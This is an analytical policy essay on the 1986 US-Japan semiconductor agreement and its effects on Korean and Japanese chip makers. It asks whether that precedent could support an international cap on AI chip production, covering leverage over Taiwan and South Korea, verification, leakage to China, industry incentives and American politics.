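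Okuyama offers another explanation for the profits of 1988: Toshiba and other leading Japanese companies had moved on to newer chips, leaving a shortage of 256K DRAMs, which Samsung deliberately kept making. Chip makers had always changed generations in this way, and Samsung could have profited from the change without the agreement.

A shift in production to the newer 1M chip cannot be the whole explanation, because that chip was scarce too. If Japanese companies had simply moved their production, 1M chips should have become plentiful and cheaper, and computer makers would have switched to them, as they had switched between earlier generations. Instead, the price of the 1M chip jumped in early 1988. Toshiba had said that MITI's guidance was holding down its 1M output, so the restraint probably contributed to both shortages.

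The Korean government deserves less credit than popular accounts of its industrial policy might suggest. In the 1970s it directed cheap loans to the conglomerates, which helped them grow big enough to bear large losses. But Kim finds that it gave their chip businesses no meaningful direct help in the difficult years from 1983 to 1986. Officials even persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 256K chip, because they feared a trade conflict with the United States.

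State support grew after that. According to the Los Angeles Times, the government paid for more than half of a $360 million programme of joint chip research between 1986 and 1993. This support was small compared with the companies' own spending. Samsung alone expected to invest $1.3 billion in chip production in 1992.

### What would have happened without the agreement

Samsung and Hyundai entered the market in 1983 and had already taken large losses by the time the agreement was signed. The agreement may have affected how fast they grew and perhaps whether they survived, but it could not have affected whether they started. It would therefore be wrong to measure its effect by comparing Korea's actual growth with a world in which Korea had no chip industry.

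If the negotiations had failed in July 1986, the United States would probably have imposed duties on Japanese DRAMs. Korean companies would not have had to pay them, so they would have had an advantage in the American market even without the agreement. The agreement added pressure on MITI to raise prices in other markets too, which led MITI to restrain production.

Free trade is a better comparison for estimating the effect of restricting Japanese chips at all. Korean companies would probably have made good profits in 1988 even under free trade, because DRAMs would have been scarce anyway.

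However, even a modest effect on prices could have raised Korean profits substantially. A 256K DRAM sold for about $3.50 at the end of 1988, whereas the usual decline in prices would have brought it down to about $1.24. If the agreement caused a quarter of this gap and a Korean company's full cost was $2.00 per chip (both numbers are invented), the price without the agreement would have been about $2.94. That is only 16% lower, but it would have reduced the company's profit per chip by more than a third, from $1.50 to $0.94.

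Bown is therefore about right that the shortage "arguably accelerated" Korean entry, if entry includes both Goldstar's arrival and the expansion of companies that had already started. Kim goes further and calls the trade agreements a main cause of Korea's success, along with the conglomerates and the state. He has good evidence that the high prices of 1987–88 rescued Samsung, but it does not separate the effect of the agreement from the boom in demand.

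### Whether the agreement ruined Japan's chip industry

Many people in Japan blame the agreement for the later collapse of the country's memory business. Okuyama, who runs a chip company, argues that American control of Japanese prices opened a price gap with American and Korean companies, and that the strong yen widened it. He thinks these two factors raised Japanese prices by between tens of percent and 200%, while over-engineering, a common criticism of Japanese chips, could account for only 10% to 20%.

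The price floors could have had this effect in late 1986, when they were higher than the prices Japanese companies wanted to charge. But the floors stopped constraining DRAM prices in 1987. Japanese companies could then have cut their American prices without breaking the agreement, but chose not to because they could sell their chips for more.

Japanese firms also earned most of the extra profit. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory producers, about 90% of which were Japanese. He thinks the floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. Bown adds that some Japanese companies spent the profits on research and plants for the next generation of chips. Because the agreement left Japanese firms with more money to invest, it is unlikely to have directly caused their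 ruin.

The timing of the decline also counts against the popular claim, though not decisively. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) finds that Japanese companies kept more than 70% of the market for standard DRAMs until around 1990, after which their share fell sharply, to around 10% by 2008. On the Dataquest figures, Japan lost more than 20 percentage points between 1987 and 1991, while the first agreement was in force, and Korea gained about 16. But most of Japan's loss came later, when there were no price floors.

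Chuma and Hashimoto, the latter a former research director at Hitachi, attribute the later losses to the growing complexity of markets, factories and manufacturing processes, which Japanese companies handled less well than their competitors. They point to larger silicon wafers in the early 1990s, the difficulty of making 64M DRAMs, and a collapse in DRAM prices in 1996.

Japanese companies had good technology and dominated the presentations of new DRAMs at the field's main chip-design conference from the 256K generation to the 1G, but they were slower to turn this research into cheap products. A survey by the University of California, Berkeley found that in the early 1990s American plants generally processed wafers faster and delivered more reliably than Japanese ones, although Japanese plants still got more good chips from each wafer.

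The difference in costs was clearest in the 16M DRAM. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its chip to 71% of the size of its first version, while Micron's chip was 28% of the size of that first NEC version. Micron could therefore fit about two and a half times as many chips on a wafer, which gave it a large cost advantage when prices collapsed. People in the Japanese industry called this the "Micron shock". Samsung became the first to sell 128M DRAMs commercially. Fujitsu left the standard DRAM business in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi in 2002, while NEC and Hitachi moved theirs into a joint venture, Elpida, in 1999.

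The agreement may have contributed to this indirectly. Micron and Samsung were both in financial trouble in the mid-1980s, and both made large profits from the high prices of 1988. If either would otherwise have given up DRAMs, the agreement helped preserve a competitor that later beat the Japanese companies on cost. This is a more plausible version of the popular claim, but it depends on how much of the price increase the agreement caused. It also does not explain why the Japanese companies, which earned much more from the same high prices, did not stay ahead.

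### Micron's case against Korea

American chip makers that had wanted protection from Japan were soon losing sales to Korea. In April 1992 Micron filed a dumping case against Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. Samsung's final dumping margin was only 0.74%.

The International Trade Commission split three to three on injury in May 1993, which counted as a finding against the Korean companies. Anne Brunsdale, who had been sceptical about the harm from Japanese imports in the 1980s, voted no. After an appeal, the Commerce Department treated Samsung's margin as negligible and excluded it from the duties, so a court told the commission to reconsider injury without counting Samsung's chips.

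The commission still found injury. USITC's *DRAMs of One Megabit and Above From the Republic of Korea* (1996) gives its reasons, which show how fast the two smaller Korean companies had grown. They sold almost no DRAMs in the United States in 1989. In the first nine months of 1992, their American sales, measured in bits, equalled almost three-quarters of American production. Over the same period, American producers' share of their home market fell from 44.5% to 28.9%. Korean chips were cheaper than American ones in 75 of the commission's 109 price comparisons.

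Much of this growth came after the first agreement's price floors had ended, so the floors cannot have caused it directly. But the growth does show that restraining only one country gave American producers little lasting protection. Buyers that wanted cheaper chips could turn to Korea, so a new restraint would have had to cover Korean companies as well.

The European Community did extend its restraint in this way. It accepted undertakings from all three Korean companies in its own dumping case, according to a decision published by the European Union. Bown says the companies agreed to raise their prices and that the arrangement lasted until 1997.

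Korea offered the United States an agreement similar to Japan's, but Washington did not pursue it. American computer makers had only recently got rid of the price floors on Japanese chips and would have had good reason to oppose new ones. The duties at stake were also much lower than in 1986, when Japan's biggest DRAM makers faced duties that could have shut them out of the American market. Under the final margins, Samsung, the largest Korean producer, faced a duty of less than 1% and had little reason to accept a price floor to avoid it.

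The duties on Hyundai and Goldstar stayed in force for the rest of the decade. Korea challenged them at the WTO in 1997, and the Department of Commerce revoked the order after Micron withdrew from a review of the case in September 2000.

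## Whether the precedent carries over to AI chips

AI chips are processors for training and running large AI models, usually packaged with fast memory. Some researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic, and they want governments to be able to limit how many of these chips the world makes. Most of the plants are in Taiwan and South Korea. If the United States wanted such a limit, it would need both governments to limit their companies' output, much as Japan's government did in 1987.

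### What the proposals would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would limit chip production. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs, restricts some AI research and puts nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres.

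Under Article VI of the draft, the coalition would monitor AI chips from the manufacture of the processor and its memory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 allows the coalition's Executive Council to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", with room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". The limits are meant to stop a country from building up chips or plants, then leaving the agreement and developing superintelligence before anyone could react.

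The draft therefore permits a cap but does not require one. It favors continued production because the chips have many safe uses, and it treats a complete ban as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If a chip lasts five years (an assumption for illustration), replacing old ones takes about 4 million new chips a year. An annual cap of 4.4 million chips would then let the stock grow by about 2% in the first year.

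Few proposals go as far as capping production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that two included a cap and six included tracking of new chips.

For Article VI, Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as missile-plant inspections, nuclear safeguards and the CoCom export controls, but not the 1986 agreement. These are good precedents for inspections and export bans. They offer much less guidance on how one government might get an ally's private companies to make less of a profitable civilian product, which is where the chip agreement is most relevant. Someone who wanted to use it as a precedent would need six premises:

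1. Washington can make refusal costlier than consent.
2. Allied governments can restrain their companies.
3. Inspectors can measure compliance.
4. Producers outside the agreement cannot fill the gap.
5. Restraint can pay the companies that accept it.
6. American politics will sustain the policy.

Scher and colleagues do not argue for a cap this way. Koopmanschap and Barten address the third and fourth premises, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

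### Who makes AI chips now

| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

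TSMC makes chips that other companies design. Scher and colleagues say that it makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only two or three plants probably run the process used to make most AI chips in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or quality.

High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips. All three of its makers were already producing DRAMs in the 1980s. SK Hynix was then Hyundai's chip business, which later absorbed Goldstar's.

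Production is spreading to the United States, but slowly. TSMC has committed $265 billion to its site in Arizona. President Trump said in December 2026 that the total was $365 billion, but *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the extra $100 billion was part of the sum already announced. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production due in the second half of 2029 (Lee Min-hyung, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, 2026). Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks American production is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). So for some years, a cap on AI chips would mainly restrict plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

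### Washington's leverage over its allies

Japan signed in 1986 because duties would probably have followed if it had refused. Since 2018 the United States has pressed chip-making allies several times:

| Date | What Washington wanted | Its main lever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | The Netherlands to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China | Diplomatic pressure | The Dutch government did not renew the export licence |
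| 2020 | TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company | A licence rule for foreign plants that use American equipment | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China | American controls that Washington could extend to foreign products | Both governments introduced controls |
| January 2026 | Taiwanese companies to build plants in the United States | Tariffs | A promise of $250 billion in investment |
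| November 2026 | South Korea to address "excess capacity" in chips and other industries | A 15% tariff that could rise to 25% | Unresolved |

The Huawei rule shows how much power American equipment gives Washington. TSMC cannot run its plants without American machines, so it gave up Huawei, its second-largest customer, and Taiwan's government did not have to sign anything. The Commerce Department could in principle cap output without an agreement by requiring a licence for every AI chip that a foreign plant makes with American tools and issuing only a fixed number. This would be a much harsher threat than the 1986 duties, which would have made Japanese memory chips more expensive in the United States but would not have stopped anyone from making them.

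But TSMC lost only one customer under the rule, and others soon took up the capacity. A cap would limit its total sales, so it would have far more reason to resist. Carrying out the threat would also cut off the American companies that depend on TSMC. In 1986 the dumping cases made a similar threat credible, because they would have led to duties without a decision by the president. No comparable process would punish Taiwan for making too many AI chips, so Taipei could reasonably wonder whether Washington would carry out its threat.

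Tariffs have been a less stable tool. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and the administration has been replacing them under Section 301, the law the American chip industry used in 1985. In July it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and many other economies for failing to keep out products of forced labour (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*).

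The trade deal with Taiwan mixed threats with benefits. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026). In return, the United States promised a general tariff of 15% and preferential treatment under any chip tariff imposed on national security grounds (Section 232), according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In June Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked Washington to settle that treatment before the chip tariff took effect, and said the tariff should come as late as possible (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026). The threat of a tariff was evidently influencing Taiwan's policy before Washington had set the rate.

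These benefits reward companies for adding capacity. Focus Taiwan reports that a Taiwanese company building an American plant may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the chip duty. Once the plant is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A production cap would therefore work against the deal Washington has just made.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the planned chip tariff similarly in September, saying companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect duties (Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026)). South Korea's deal promises only that its chips will face terms no worse than its competitors' (Stan (2026), *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*).

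The Korean case comes closest to 1986. In March 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced inquiries into foreign overcapacity (*Initiation of Section 301 Investigations*, 2026). In November it ruled against 14 economies, calling their practices "unreasonable" (USTR, 2026). Its evidence against South Korea included a planned cluster of chip plants in the country's southwest. The sentence about production capacity in the 1986 agreement was a milder version of the same complaint.

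Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*, reports that the South Korean government is not considering major changes to its industrial policies and would be content to keep the 15% rate. For goods already paying the 12.5% forced-labour duty, that rate would add at most 2.5 percentage points, according to Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). South Korea therefore has little reason to make concessions unless it expects the increase to 25%. However, it is too early to call the threat a failure, because the public hearing is not until 25 January 2027 and Japan held out until the last days before its own deadline.

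Washington also probably doesn't want South Korea to make fewer chips. Lee Jong-hwan, a semiconductor engineer at Sangmyung University, told the same reporter that the United States has only ever pressed for more chip plants on American soil. In December, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that fail to build in the United States.

American demands can also conflict with one another. SK Hynix wanted to send more American equipment to its plant in Dalian, China, and sales from that plant would have helped pay for two memory plants in New York. According to Lee Min-hyung, the US government did not grant the export licences, and the company's subsidiary Solidigm dropped the $45 billion New York project.

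The United States can impose large costs on its allies. It has used this power to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to attract investment, but companies remained free to sell as much as they could to everyone else. Washington has not tried demanding lower total output, which would cost companies more than either of those earlier demands.

### Governments' power over their companies

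MITI had to coordinate ten large companies, each of which had a reason to let the others cut production instead. A cap on AI chip output would involve fewer companies. As long as TSMC makes nearly all AI processors, it has little reason to worry that a rival will take the orders it gives up.

Memory would be harder to control, because the three companies that make it answer to different governments. South Korea could restrain Samsung and SK Hynix, but Micron is American and makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. If Micron were exempt, it would profit from the other two companies' restraint.

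South Korea and the United States disagree about how much control Seoul has over chip output. The Korean trade ministry says that companies' investment decisions and market demand drive production. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer attributes the expansion to "government interventions". According to *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목* (Jeong, 2026), a report from Greer's office objects to a Korean target of $200 billion in annual chip exports by 2030, which Seoul supports with tax breaks and with power and water for the plants.

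Seoul could slow the expansion by withdrawing its support if Greer is right, but the companies might build anyway if the ministry is right. Both have reason to exaggerate. The ministry is trying to avoid a tariff, and Japan played down its influence over companies when defending itself at GATT. Even if the ministry is right, a government could delay a new chip plant by refusing to supply the large amounts of electricity and water it needs. This would do little to limit the output of existing plants.

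A cap on existing plants would be more reliable if it were set by law rather than by administrative guidance, which Japanese companies evaded for months. But a law would need a vote in Taiwan's legislature, which must already review the island's trade deal, even though that deal lowers tariffs and brings other benefits. A bill to limit Taiwan's most valuable industry would be much harder to pass, particularly because many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips helps protect them from China.

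The 1986 case therefore gives some support to the second premise, because a government with weak legal powers did eventually restrain ten companies. But MITI wanted more influence over Japan's chip makers and thought they were producing too much, whereas the governments of Taiwan and South Korea want their chip makers to grow.

### Counting chips instead of estimating costs

Compliance with an output cap should be much easier to check than compliance with a price floor, because inspectors mainly need to count the chips produced. In 1986 the Commerce Department had to estimate each company's costs to set price floors, and its first floors were badly wrong.

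*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting plants to confirm that they make no more than a set number of chips, or make only approved designs. It says satellite images and electricity readings could confirm that a plant has shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cameras, interviews with employees, inventory audits and records of who has held each component.

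Inspectors could also compare records from different companies. Suppose that memory makers ship 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a year, and TSMC reports 900,000 finished chips with eight stacks each. Those chips use 7.2 million stacks, leaving 800,000, enough for 100,000 undeclared chips. If inspectors can confirm that packaging ruined 5% of all the stacks, or 400,000, they still have to account for another 400,000, enough for 50,000 chips, which might be in a warehouse. A company that wanted to hide production would need its suppliers to falsify their records too.

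Deciding what to count is harder. Paragraph 7 of the draft treaty does not define a unit. If the cap counted chips, computing power could keep growing, because new chips do more work than old ones. If a fifth of the world's chips wore out each year and each replacement were twice as powerful, total computing power would grow by 20% in the first year, even though the number of chips stayed the same. A cap on computing power would avoid this. The draft already measures clusters of chips by their computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

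Companies would also design chips to fall outside the definition. After the United States restricted sales of the A100 chip to China in 2022, Nvidia sold a version there with slower connections between chips, which the rules allowed. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, but they expect designs to change. Monitoring chips from the plant onward would at least prevent the kind of evasion Motorola managed in 1986 with unpackaged chips.

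A cap would require inspectors inside chip plants, and getting them access may be the biggest obstacle, because the plants' methods are among the most closely guarded secrets in industry. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a good precedent for working around Taiwan's awkward legal status, but it is less reassuring about trade secrets, because a competitor could gain much more from seeing inside a TSMC plant than an ordinary power reactor.

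Secret chip plants seem a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a plant that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

Chips that already exist are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the estimated 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. A production cap would not affect chips already hidden. Still, AI chips have a clearer advantage over the memory chips of 1986 on this premise than on the other five.

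### Whether Chinese producers could fill the gap

Korean memory makers were at first too small to replace much Japanese output, but they caught up within a decade. Chinese companies are the obvious candidates to do the same with AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe China's supply chain as emerging and already able to make "some notable AI chips".

Suppose the countries in an agreement would have made 95 of every 100 AI chips and agree to make only 65. If the cap leads Chinese producers to make 10 chips instead of 5, they replace 5 of the missing 30, a leakage rate of 17%. If it leads them to make 25, the rate is 67%. Only growth caused by the cap counts as leakage. China is already trying to expand its chip production, and much of that expansion would happen without a cap.

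Chinese companies' limited access to chipmaking equipment is the main reason to expect less leakage than in the 1990s. Samsung could buy designs from Micron and machines from Japan because nobody was trying to stop it. Chinese companies cannot buy EUV machines, which only ASML makes, and their access to other advanced equipment is restricted. They have made AI chips with older machines, but this is slower and more expensive. A cap would reduce that disadvantage by raising the price of AI chips, so a Chinese plant with high costs could profit from chips it would otherwise sell at a loss.

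Leakage also matters for a different reason when the purpose is safety, because the harm depends on who gets the additional chips. In 1986 the members of the agreement cared about prices and market share, so an outsider's small increase in output harmed them only a little. Additional AI chips might make no difference if they were spread among thousands of ordinary businesses, but a single government could use the same number to train a dangerous system. A leakage rate of 17% could therefore be acceptable in a trade agreement and still defeat a safety agreement.

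Scher and colleagues deal with this by making China a founding member. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without wider enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are about AI systems, not chip production, but they explain why the draft includes more than American allies.

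The 1986 precedent offers no help in getting China to join a cap on AI chip output, because Japan depended on the United States for its defence and much of its export market, while China is a rival. China called overcapacity "a false issue" in response to the latest American complaints about its industries, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The United States proposes to add 20% to the duties on Chinese goods, or 40% if the two countries' trade truce collapses. Years of high tariffs have not persuaded Beijing to limit its industrial output, so it would probably accept a cap only if it wanted one.

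The fourth premise is plausible for a few years if only allies join the cap, and it becomes weaker as Chinese manufacturing improves. It would be much stronger if China joined, but American pressure on allies would then be a small part of what the agreement depended on.

### Whether restraint would pay

Japanese companies earned most of the extra profit from the higher memory prices of the late 1980s. A cap on AI chip output could similarly reward the manufacturers, but they would have to share the gain with the companies that design the chips.

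Suppose that a designer sells a million chips a year for $30,000 each. It pays a manufacturer $3,000 per chip, of which $1,000 covers running costs, so the manufacturer earns $2 billion. A cap then reduces output by 20%. If the elasticity of demand is 1, the designer can charge $37,500. To still earn $2 billion from 800,000 chips, the manufacturer must earn $2,500 on each, so it must charge $3,500. That is $500 more than before, or one-fifteenth of the designer's $7,500 price increase. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a manufacturer as hard to replace as TSMC could easily earn more under a cap.

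Limiting output is less attractive to companies when the market is growing. In 1986 Japanese companies had idle plants and heavy losses, so they gave up little by producing less. Chip makers today are trying to keep up with orders. *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout* (Faisal, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung answered the American complaint about overcapacity by saying that chips are in short supply and prices are soaring. Companies building plants to meet this demand would have to give up sales they expected from those plants.

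Suppose demand in the example grows by 30% a year for three years. Without a cap, the designer could sell about 2.2 million chips at $30,000 each, for $66 billion in revenue. The table shows what happens if a cap keeps output at one million.

| Elasticity of demand | Price under the cap | Revenue under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $145,200 | $145 billion |
| 1 | $66,000 | $66 billion |
| 2 | $44,500 | $44.5 billion |

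If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the cap leaves the industry's revenue unchanged and saves it the cost of making another 1.2 million chips, but if the elasticity is 2, revenue falls by a third. Nobody knows what the elasticity for AI chips will be several years ahead. Demand may respond little to price at first, because the big AI companies badly want more computing power, and may respond more later as they find ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

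Some companies would lose in every case. ASML earns most of its money from machines for new or expanding plants, and it would get none of the extra profit from scarcer chips. The Netherlands would give up sales for the benefit of companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Building contractors and other equipment makers would have the same problem. The 1986 negotiators could largely ignore such suppliers, but a cap on AI chips would need Dutch cooperation to keep machines from chipmakers outside the agreement.

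Governments could compensate those who lose out under the agreement, perhaps with a fee on each chip the cap covers. Compensation would make the agreement easier to accept, but the fee would also give governments a financial interest in the number of chips.

### American politics

Well-organised American chip makers sought the 1986 agreement, and its price floors did not last long once computer makers had organised against them.

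A cap on AI chips would reverse these positions. TSMC and the Korean memory makers supply Nvidia and other American chip designers, whose chips go into the data centres of American cloud and AI companies. Those companies would be in the position the computer makers were in after the 1986 agreement, except that they are far richer and already have influence in Washington. No large group of American manufacturers is asking for protection from too many AI chips.

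American companies' interests differ somewhat, whereas in 1986 the industry at least agreed that it wanted higher prices. Nvidia might earn more if chips were scarce, as the designer in the example could, while cloud companies would pay the higher price. Micron would benefit from higher memory prices if the cap on its own output were high enough. But a company that hopes to sell many more chips next year is unlikely to lobby for a limit, especially one that might become stricter.

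The present administration is also trying to expand chip production. Trump joined TSMC's chairman in December to break ground on the next phase of the Arizona site. Threats of new tariffs may not have much public support. Reuters reports a poll, taken after the Republicans' losses in the November elections, in which 62% of respondents favoured efforts to repeal Trump's tariffs.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They think support could come from people who worry about AI, including those more concerned about unemployment or war than about superintelligence. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A serious accident could quickly bring more supporters.

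Such a movement might get an agreement signed, but it is less clear who would defend it afterwards. The Semiconductor Industry Association kept pressing Washington to enforce the 1986 agreement because its members lost money whenever Japan failed to comply. No company would lose money if an AI chip cap were breached. Officials, inspectors and campaigners would have to monitor compliance without that incentive, while companies that wanted more chips would have a strong reason to lobby every year for a higher limit.

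This makes the sixth premise the weakest. The 1986 agreement counts against a cap in two ways. It is evidence that Washington will restrict foreign supply when an organised American industry wants it to, and that the restriction becomes vulnerable when organised buyers object.

### A limit that also binds the United States

The United States sought a commercial advantage in 1986, and almost all the obligations fell on Japan. A safety cap on AI chip output would serve a goal that allies might share, and it could apply to American plants as well. Their consent could therefore mean something different from Japan's in 1986.

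An ally that fears superintelligence may prefer a limit on everyone to no limit at all, even though it would like an exemption for itself. The ten chip makers in the earlier example had the same preference. A threat of sanctions can then reassure each member that the rest will comply, and a government could willingly accept that threat. But if South Korea's government does not believe superintelligence is dangerous, the sanctions only pressure it to comply. Applying the same rule to American plants would make the demand fairer but would not make South Korea's agreement voluntary.

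The same rule can also burden some countries much more than others. The United States makes few AI chips, so a limit on production alone would mostly restrict Taiwanese and Korean companies, although American buyers would pay more. The complete draft treaty is more balanced because it also bans training runs above a threshold that some models had already passed when Scher and colleagues proposed it. That ban would restrict American AI companies more than almost anyone else. Washington could therefore more credibly claim to share the burden if it proposed the whole treaty rather than only a chip cap.

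In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls the following year. Acting first probably made the American request for those controls easier to accept. It also gave American equipment makers a commercial reason to want the allies' controls, since Japanese and Dutch competitors could otherwise have taken their sales.

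The allies would also care about who sets the limit. In the draft, the Executive Council decides on production caps, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Other countries with "specific leverage over AI development," possibly including South Korea and the Netherlands, might join later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI processors, would not sign but would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, so it could have no vote on how many it may produce.

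Allies would probably judge Washington's motives by how the cap treated new plants in the United States. TSMC is investing in Arizona and SK Hynix in Indiana partly because of American pressure. If a cap let those sites keep growing while output fell in Taiwan and South Korea, both governments would have good reason to see the cap as another attempt to move the industry to America.
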